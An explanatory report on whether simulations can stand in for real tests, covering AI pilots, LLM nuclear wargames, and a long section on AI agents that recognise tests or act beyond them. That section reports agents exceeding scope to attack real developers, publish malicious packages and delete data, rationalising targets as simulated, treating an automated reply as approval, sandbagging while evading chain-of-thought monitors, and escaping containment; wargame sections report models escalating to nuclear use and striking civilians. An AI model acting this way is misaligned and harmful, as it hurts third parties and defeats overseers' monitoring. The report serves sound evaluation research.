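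In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising. An agent can depend on the details of the aircraft it trained with, so moving it to another aircraft is itself a test. In the simulations in *BVR Sim* (2026), an agent trained on the F-16 gave tactical commands, and a lower-level controller turned them into movements of the aircraft. When the agent moved to an F-22, it won 80 per cent of 960 fights if the controller had the F-22's settings, and none if it kept the F-16's. An agent trained on five types of aircraft still won only 0.3 per cent of its F-22 fights with the wrong settings. A converted F-16 is much closer to the X-62A than an F-22 is, so the difficulty should be smaller.

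By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA's next aim is combat beyond visual range, where a pilot can't look out of the cockpit to check the sensor readings.

### What flight physics doesn't cover

A simulator can model an aircraft's movements accurately and still predict poorly how well the AI will find its target. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes between these two problems. The researchers trained an interceptor drone in simulation, but in its first real flights it had trouble keeping a moving target in view. They could not tell whether its flying or its vision was the cause.

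They therefore replaced the real target with a virtual one, whose position the drone received directly. The drone could then intercept the target and flew much as it had in simulation, so the researchers concluded that the controller had transferred successfully. However, the simulated runs ended when the drone reached its target, so its training had never covered what to do next. The real drone flew straight through the virtual target and sometimes turned sharply to find it again.

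Bad weather and poor light make sensing harder, and an enemy can deliberately make it harder still. Jamming can block a radio link, a satellite navigation signal or a radar. The X-62A's infrared sensor emits no signal and does not need radar, but clouds can hide a target from it, and flares can imitate a hot engine. An AI trained only on reliable sensor readings has had no need to learn when to discount them.

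The enemy's choices also determine how often these problems occur. Suppose an interceptor hits 90 per cent of its targets in trials but only 20 per cent when the enemy jams it. If the enemy jams a fraction *q* of the attacks,

success in the field = 90% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q*

With jamming in half the attacks, the interceptor succeeds 55 per cent of the time. If the enemy notices that jamming works and uses it in 90 per cent of attacks, the rate falls to 27 per cent. An enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails, whereas the weather doesn't depend on how well the weapon copes with it.

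The war in Ukraine has shown this with weapons simpler than an AI pilot. Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, became much less accurate there once Russian forces learnt to jam the satellite signals, even though the shell's aerodynamics had not changed.

Developers can train an agent against opponents that adapt. The Applied Physics Laboratory's strongest AlphaDogfight agent learnt by fighting earlier versions of itself, and Shield AI uses a league of increasingly capable opponents. But these opponents can only use what the simulator contains, so they can't learn to use decoys if it has none.

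### The F-35's simulated enemies

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) is meant to simulate combat conditions that real test ranges lack. It runs the F-35 fighter's own software in a simulated battle, with human pilots at the controls. The F-35's testers needed to know how it would perform against large numbers of modern enemy weapons, but had no range where they could fly against them. Although the F-35 is not an AI pilot, testers of autonomous aircraft will have the same problem. Smith (2018) says in *Joint Simulation Environment*, a US Navy presentation, that a significant share of the operational test points could not be flown on open-air ranges.

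The test plan called for 64 simulated missions. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* lists 11 on defence against enemy aircraft, 22 on defence against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

Building and validating the simulator took years longer than planned. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) recorded repeated delays from 2015 onwards. The F-35 team finished its required flights on the main range in Nevada in September 2019, but did not run the simulated missions until September 2023. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies against its requirements at that point, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The responsible test agencies had nevertheless accredited it, meaning they accepted it for this particular use.

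DOT&E published its report on the F-35's tests in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the following month. The armed forces had already been flying the aircraft for years, so the wait delayed its evaluation more than its entry into service.

According to DOT&E, to validate the simulator, the team compared its results with data from F-35 flight tests, for individual components and for the whole system. This is a sound check on the simulated aircraft. But the simulator's main purpose was to represent battles that nobody could stage, so there were no flight data from those battles for comparison. Engineers can check one simulated radar against measurements and intelligence about the real one. They have much less data for checking a simulation of many radars and missile crews working together, especially if those crews change their tactics.

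### How far simulation can replace flight tests

One argument for testing mostly in simulation is that it allows many more trials than flying does. Shield AI's agents complete millions of simulated dogfights a day, while the X-62A made 21 flights for ACE in about ten months. Real dogfights are also dangerous, even in training, and American F-16 and F/A-18 pilots have had dozens of mid-air collisions over recent decades. According to GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute, simulation also avoids some of the cost and maintenance of flight tests. Even a flawed simulation of a dense air defence network may be useful if the network would otherwise be left out of the test.

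Testers object that nobody knows how good the simulation is until an aircraft has flown. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Copp that before then "it's all guesswork". An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the agents and measure how the results differ from the simulator's. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* also reports that there is no established way to certify a machine-learning agent to control an aircraft. Developers therefore have no accepted standard for how much simulated testing is enough.

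Gray and his colleagues want to keep using simulation. They feed data from the X-62A's flights back into the simulator and train the agents on the improved version. The disagreement is about what simulated results can justify on their own, and the answer depends on the kind of error. A few flights showed that Shield AI's agent closed in too fast, but flights over California cannot show how it would react to an enemy jammer that the Air Force has never seen.

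## What can a wargame show about an AI adviser?

Engineers can compare an AI pilot's simulated flights with real ones. Researchers have no real cases to compare for an AI system that advises a president in a nuclear crisis, so they test such systems in wargames. Armed forces already have a use for the results. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, an American defence project in which language models draft operations plans and play out possible courses of action under human oversight.

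### How a game with language models works

A wargame's designers write a scenario, assign the roles and list the actions players can choose from each turn. A language model can be a player or the referee.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) designed a game in which two models lead fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power has more warheads and the other has the larger army. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move and announces what it intends to do. It then chooses one of 30 actions, which may differ from the announcement. Both sides choose at the same time.

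Each action has a number that is hidden from the models. Complete surrender is −95, a return to pre-crisis positions is 0, a limited nuclear strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The side with the higher number generally gains territory, and a wider gap brings a larger gain. A lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end wins.

These rules could produce escalation by themselves. A player that offers a concession while its opponent keeps fighting loses ground and gets no credit in the scoring for the lives it saves. A player can win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, as long as its opponent doesn't do the same that turn. The models never saw the numbers, but they saw the result of every turn and could learn which choices gained territory.

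### Comparing models with experts

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues reported that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. This drew attention to the risk but left open whether people would have done the same. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues therefore compared three models with 214 national-security experts, who played in 48 teams (*Human vs. Machine*, 2024).

The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which many Chinese militia boats confronted an aircraft carrier and its escorts. They first recommended when American forces should open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president used the weapon regardless of their advice, and a misfire caused Chinese casualties. The teams then planned a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the game 80 times. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person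 team.

The teams' advice had no effect on what happened next, so the game needed no referee and the teams' choices were easy to compare. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, however, the test could miss moderate differences.

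All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Payne describes the study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than people, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

Changes to the set-up also affected the models' advice. When a model wrote a longer discussion before deciding, it chose more actions, and more aggressive ones. Lamparth and colleagues settled on about 1,050 words per move after seeing these effects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closer to the experts' level of aggression at that length than with no discussion, so their agreement with the experts partly reflects the researchers' choice of length. The president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

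Yet the models' advice did not differ significantly when the researchers described every team member as a strict pacifist rather than an aggressive sociopath. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the instructions stressed that they must discuss their options. A government could not have used these models to find out how a cautious cabinet and a reckless one would differ.

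### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The table shows how often each reached the higher levels of escalation:

| Model | Reached 450 (limited nuclear strike) | Reached 850 (threat against cities) | Chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | never |
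| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | once |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | never |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 per cent of the games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count appears to include any action numbered 450 or more, in which case a threat against cities would count even if nobody had fired a weapon.

GPT-5.2 started two all-out nuclear wars, but by accident. The game sometimes replaces a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to imitate errors and unauthorised launches. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, but the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Some of Payne's footnotes nevertheless describe these wars as the model's choice. Claude never chose all-out war in 14 appearances, but that record is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 23 per cent in games like these.

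None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. They backed down after 18 per cent of actions at 450 or above according to the main text, but 14 per cent according to an appendix. Since the scoring penalises backing down, these figures are poor evidence that nuclear threats fail between real states.

The largest change in behaviour came with deadlines. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, a difference that chance would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines. In one, the players read that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation" and that success required nuclear action. In another, they read that they should consider all options because defeat would destroy their country's independence.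 The model may have been responding to these warnings rather than to the deadline.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two. He says GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the game did not enforce the deadline, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would separate them.

He also answers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to escalate. Each model played both countries, and the three behaved very differently under the same descriptions. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities, so the rules don't force every pair of models to escalate. But the setting could have made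 all three more aggressive without removing the differences between them, so the games are better evidence of those differences than of how aggressive any model is in general.

The descriptions of the leaders may also have shaped what the models wrote. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. But the game's instructions describe one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini was playing that leader in some of the passages Payne quotes. Claude wrote something similar in the same role. Gemini's actions are better evidence for the label. They matched its announcements only half the time, compared with 72 to 75 per cent for the other two models.

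### Strikes on civilian targets

To test whether models would choose unlawful targets, Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose to strike civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on, with the study's average casualty score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

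This test has an advantage over measuring escalation, because a model's choices can be judged against the law. We can say that an adviser should not recommend bombing a civilian target without knowing how a real war would have ended. The rates still depend on the list of actions, since a model can't choose an unlawful strike that isn't on the list. In the field, it is also often hard to tell whether an enemy is using a building for military purposes, and choosing from a list hardly tests that judgment. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

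### How the referee shapes the result

Early wargames in the 1820s used tables and dice to decide the outcome when, say, a cannon fired on a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many referees relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026, preprint) traces the long argument that followed. A referee who is free to judge can deal with moves the rules didn't anticipate, but brings personal biases that fixed rules would limit. The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin calls the referee the game's dominant player, because the referee decides what happens to everyone else.

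Epstein measured this influence on 378 actions from nine games about the aftermath of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The players followed a script, so they couldn't react to a ruling. Each action came with a claimed chance of success and arguments for and against it. The referee turned these into a target for a 20-sided die, and the rolls were the same for every referee.

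One player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success, and the die showed 10. Under the published rules, the player needed 9 and received a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could set its own target, required 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed on the same roll.

The AI referees' rulings also varied between runs. A second run changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when the referees started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, and 14 to 16 per cent when they set the target freely. Replacing one AI referee with another changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same one, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

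The overall success rate can hide these changes. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Total successes rose only from 271 to 279, but a single reversal can change the story if a lot depends on it. One of the exercise's published findings was that a new generation of AI agents would resume the work of the agents behind the attack. This happened in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. The finding depended on only 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it held changed for every referee that Epstein ran a second time. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, held in all nine games in every first run and in eight games in one repeat.

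Epstein's experiment can't show which referee was right, because the exercise had no correct answers. It also covers only one exercise, which was not military, and the project that created the exercise also ran the test. But it gives a practical way to check a wargame, by running the referee twice and counting the rulings behind each conclusion.

Payne's fixed rules avoid this noise because, apart from the accidents, the same actions in the same situation always have the same effect on territory. But every game also applies the designer's assumption that escalation gains ground, so repeating the games can't show whether that assumption is wrong.

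A numerical combat simulator can replace the referee for questions about movement, range and ammunition. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used one to test attack plans written by language models. An opponent that predicted the attackers' movements and responded to them was 31.8 per cent better at suppressing the plans than one that followed fixed rules. This kind of simulator can show that a sensible-sounding plan can't work, but not whether an ally would desert or a president would back down.

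### The dispute over validity

The most basic objection to these games is that nobody can check them against a real war, because no nuclear-armed great powers have fought the kind that Payne simulates. Epstein cites a group of military analysts who warn that the opposite of a valid game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". Detailed scenarios and pages of fluent reasoning from a model could make decision makers more likely to trust an invalid game.

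Critics also object that players have nothing real to lose. That is true of human players too, so a model that agrees with the 214 experts has been shown only to play the game as experts play it. Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier case in which the American military replaced human players with computer models and saw more "rational" play but also more nuclear use.

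However, the missing stakes are a less serious flaw when the player is a language model, because in a real crisis it would still be reading and writing text, whereas human players would face real danger. The wargame could still mislead if the model would treat that text differently in a real crisis. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and a briefing addressed to "President Alpha" is an obvious clue.

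Defenders of these games say they can be useful without predicting a war, because they let researchers compare models under the same rules. Drinkall argues from such comparisons that choosing a model for military use means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A difference between models is more convincing if it persists when the rules change. For example, researchers could change Payne's scoring so that restraint wins allies, then check whether Claude still escalates more often than GPT-5.2 when there is no deadline. If it does, the difference is less likely to come from the scoring.

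The models differed from one another in all three experiments, even though the experiments had different designs. Their choices also changed with the length of the discussion in Lamparth and colleagues' game and with the kind of scenario in Payne's. These findings matter to a military buyer even if nobody knows the right response to the crisis, because two officers who describe the same events differently could receive opposite advice. The models tested are no longer the newest, but researchers can run the same games with their successors.

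The games can't be used to estimate the probability that an AI adviser would cause escalation in a real crisis. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear level in 64 per cent of its 14 appearances. The rate was 100 per cent in the eight appearances with deadlines and 17 per cent in the open-ended ones, so the overall rate depends on Payne's mix of games. Nobody knows what mix of crises will occur, or whether the rate for each kind would be the same outside the game.

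The three experiments also don't show how a person would respond to the advice. Payne's and Drinkall's models made the decisions themselves, and the president in Lamparth and colleagues' game used the weapon whatever his advisers said. A real official might reject a reckless suggestion or trust it too much. When members of the public used medical chatbots, models that performed well alone did not lead them to good decisions. Researchers could test how an AI adviser affects decisions by giving one to half of a group of expert teams and comparing the two halves' choices under the same scenario and rules.

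## What happens when an AI recognises the test, or acts beyond it?

A language model may recognise from a made-up company name or an empty inbox that it is being tested, and may act differently for that reason alone. Even trivial flaws in a simulation can therefore matter, including those with no bearing on the task. An autopilot, by contrast, can't discover that it is in a flight simulator, and if the simulator gets the drag wrong, engineers can measure the error and allow for it.

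### How recognition distorts the result

Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of tests as tests, and mistakes a share *f* of real situations for tests. It does something harmful at a rate *T* when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate *R* when it thinks the situation is real. If nothing else differs between the two settings,

harmful rate in tests − harmful rate in real use = (*q* − *f*) × (*T* − *R*)

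For example, a model might recognise 80 per cent of tests, mistake 5 per cent of real situations for tests, and cause harm 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent when it doesn't. Testers would see it cause harm in 2.8 per cent of tests, but it would cause harm in about 9.6 per cent of real situations. Testers could also overestimate the danger, because a model might take more risks in a test where nobody can be hurt.

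Developers can reduce the error by making tests harder to recognise, which brings *q* closer to *f*. They can also try to train a model to act the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, which brings *T* closer to *R*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for evaluation awareness, but the error also depends on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, since a model that recognised every test and behaved no differently would still give accurate results.

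Recognition can also spoil tests of ability, because a model may deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. Researchers call this sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted.

Those monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Testers also read this reasoning to tell whether a model has recognised a test, so that will become harder too.

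### Making a test look like ordinary use

It is difficult to hide every clue that an AI is being tested. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. AISI had tried to conceal where the agent was, but the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Because AISI tests AI, an agent that knows it is working for the institute has a strong hint that it is being tested.

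OpenAI built a simulation from more than 54,000 real tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In this simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Using real tasks avoids contrived requests, which are one of the easiest signs of a test for a model to spot. But ordinary work rarely gives a model much reason to misbehave, and OpenAI's own tasks may not resemble its customers'. If the flags depended on the models' written reasoning, Astra may have received fewer partly because it reveals less in that reasoning.

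The simplest way to judge whether a test is realistic is to look for remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, but a model doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. Testers can also show a fresh copy of the model one piece of the environment at a time and ask whether it looks real. The best check would be to compare the rate of misbehaviour in the simulation with the rate in later use. OpenAI should be able to make this comparison, since it now monitors all the work Astra does with software tools for outside users, but its overview doesn't include one.

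### AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models over 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and disabled the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

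In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to strangers, and one agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. They were relying on general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

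Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), compared with 1 of 35 (3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Testers can't reset the internet between runs, as they can a practice network. The rates may therefore partly reflect what one early agent did.

AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI reports that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI had not thought instructions about internet use were necessary for models trained to behave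 well.

### What the agent believed

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that, in its written reasoning, the agent first ruled out one approach because causing real harm was "completely off the table", but later concluded that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent thought GitHub, the website where it was trying to change the code, was probably real, but appears to have wrongly decided that the developers there were part of the exercise.

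The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes experiments on this question that AISI published in October. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, and would agree that the attack was harmful before going ahead.

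Whenever Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its targets were real, it called real targets simulated. A merely confused model would probably also have called some simulated targets real. AISI sees this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue with its task.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent, so the situation alone doesn't explain the attack.

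If Mythos 5 attacks just as often after learning that its target is real, *T* and *R* are about equal for this behaviour, and a more convincing simulation would make little difference to the result. But the replays were also tests, and the model may have doubted the edited summary, in which case AISI's edit did not change what it believed.

### Tests that reached real systems by mistake

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes AISI's test, which had internet access by design, from cases in which a misconfiguration left a connection open. Anthropic has found four such misconfiguration incidents, covering seven runs, all in exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, which gave the models a reason to think any website they reached was fake. The instructions also did not specify which systems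 the models could attack.

Anthropic has studied three of the incidents in detail:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Its surroundings were simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | It could reach a copy of the entire internet | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
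| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | Downloaded the company's user data and deleted records |

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but went ahead with the attack. The company's name was similar to the fictional target's, and the model assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. For this model, doubt about permission mattered more than doubt about whether the target was real. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

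Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now says it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models wrote. To investigate further, it showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to read these outputs as evidence of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but tended not to in the middle of the task.

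Anthropic also reran the incident with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's edited summaries had no such effect. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams studied different incidents and a statement in a summary may have been less convincing to the model than direct evidence.

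Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber tests. They got out because containment failed, not because somebody had left a connection open or provided one. The Indian Express also lists Meta and Google among the companies that disclosed unwanted behaviour by their AI agents in 2026. Kumari attributes the Meta case, which involved its Muse Spark model, to weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

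### Realism against containment

A human attacker can look up documentation and download tools, so an agent tested without internet access may fail at something it could do in reality. The agent may also recognise the test because the connection is missing. But a live connection can involve people who never agreed to take part. AISI judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

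Four days before the incident began, AISI had published evidence of models cheating, which it defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Cheating does little damage in a sealed range, where testers can discard the run.

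Repeating a test makes its result more precise but gives an agent more chances to cause harm. If each run independently has a probability *p* of an unsanctioned action, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8.2 per cent of AISI's runs. At that rate, ten runs would have a 57 per cent chance of including at least one such action. This estimate is rough because AISI's runs influenced one another and used several models.

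After the incident, AISI said testers would have to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It planned tighter network controls and live monitoring that could block an agent's actions. It also planned to check that agents could solve each task by the intended route, which would remove one of the pressures that may have contributed to the July behaviour. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made security changes to its evaluations and that more work remained. It later ran the Zero Energy tests offline.

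Testers can keep some of the benefits of internet access without a live connection, for example by giving agents a local copy of a public software library. Blocking unfamiliar websites while leaving the real library open would not be enough, because agents may be able to publish software there as well as download it. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on the library that supplies most Python software. However, a local copy would lack anything the testers did not think to include, and an agent might notice the gaps.

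Live monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read models' reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's claims that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at risk. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour in its tests. Keeping the test offline protects outsiders even if a monitor is misled, provided the agent can't break out.

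### Rebuilding the incident in simulation

Testers can also study the same behaviour with an imitation of the internet, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the model worked in an isolated environment and received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. AISI wanted to see whether the model would then attempt an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people use.

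Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed one when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, so unclear instructions may explain part of the 29.2 per cent, but not all of it. Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

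The rate counts completed attacks, so it also depends on how the simulated people respond. The real maintainer in July refused the malicious code, while simulated reviewers sometimes accepted it. More suspicious reviewers would probably have lowered the rate, even if Astra had been just as willing to attack. Astra is also a more capable attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might complete more attacks from the same number of attempts. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often in general, so greater skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

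These results seem to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both could be right, because AISI tested the models on a difficult hacking task after repeated failures, while OpenAI's Codex simulation used ordinary company work. A model can behave better than its predecessor in most situations and worse in a few extreme ones. OpenAI's test would be more useful to a company that wants help with routine programming, and AISI's to one that plans to let an agent attack its own network.

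The 29.2 per cent figure also applies only to runs that began in a situation AISI already had reason to think was dangerous. If one task in 20 led to a similar situation, and Astra completed attacks at the same rate in those situations, it would complete an attack in about 1.5 per cent of all tasks. Nobody knows how often such situations arise in ordinary use, where OpenAI's safeguards would also be switched on.

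AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing that its surroundings were not real. Astra may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could be hurt, or less readily because it suspected that AISI was testing its behaviour, so it is hard to know whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

Anthropic faced the same problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped on a real network, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 had done.

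A reconstruction is more useful for measuring the effect of a change, such as clearer instructions or a new model, if the change doesn't also make the simulation easier to recognise. Developers can also run a reconstruction before a release without putting outsiders at risk, but they have to know what kind of failure to reconstruct. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

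## How faithful does a simulation need to be for a given decision?

A simulation is faithful enough for a decision if its errors are too small to change that decision. Suppose an insulin controller must keep a patient's glucose above 70 mg/dl, and a simulator that can be wrong by up to 15 predicts a lowest reading of 110. The real reading would be at least 95, so the simulator is good enough. If it predicts 80, the real reading could be 65, and the developer needs a better simulator or some other evidence. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but it settles the question only if

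distance between the prediction and the safety limit > largest likely error

Nobody can apply this test without first stating the decision. Engineers call a simulation's role in answering a particular question its context of use. In FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar for manufacturers, an agency scientist warns against questions as broad as "is the device safe?" A better question is whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst load doctors expect. The context of use also includes any other evidence that will inform the decision, such as animal tests.

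Which parts of a simulation need to be realistic can depend on the question, even when the device is the same. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) reviews the simulated patients that developers use to test automatic devices for intensive care, such as a pump that adjusts a drug dose to the patient's blood pressure. A simple patient model may be enough to test whether the pump copes with a noisy pressure signal, but the noise has to be realistic. Developers may need a more complex model to test whether the pump suits many kinds of patient, and they have to check that model across the whole range of conditions.

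### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much evidence a simulation of a medical device needs. V&V stands for verification and validation, and verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that the standard bases the amount of evidence on how much the simulation influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on how much harm a wrong decision would do. In November 2023, the FDA issued guidance based on the standard. The guidance advises manufacturers to consider how likely the harm is as well as how severe.

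Parvinian and colleagues at the FDA apply the standard to a simulated patient that a developer uses first to design a controller and later to decide whether it is ready for a clinical trial. The simulation is the only evidence in both cases, so its influence is high. They rate the overall risk as medium during design, when a mistake does little harm because more simulations and animal tests will follow, and as high at the later stage, when a mistake could injure a patient. If the developer also had results from thorough animal tests, the simulation would have less influence and would need less evidence behind it.

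The risk rating determines how thorough each check should be. When developers compare a simulation with a laboratory experiment, for example, the lowest grade requires one sample, the next several, and the highest enough to draw statistical conclusions. Before collecting the data, developers choose the grades, and the FDA recommends that they show it their plan. If the results are not good enough, developers can collect more evidence, improve the simulation or give it a smaller role in the decision.

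Neither the standard nor the guidance sets a general pass mark, so a lot depends on judgement. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) simulated the metal plates that hold broken ribs together and used the simulation for two decisions. The simulation was the only evidence on whether extra screw holes would weaken a plate, but for plates with new shapes it supplemented physical tests. Park and Lee rated the first use as riskier. They ran the same checks for both, at the level the riskier use required, and varied only how much error they would accept.

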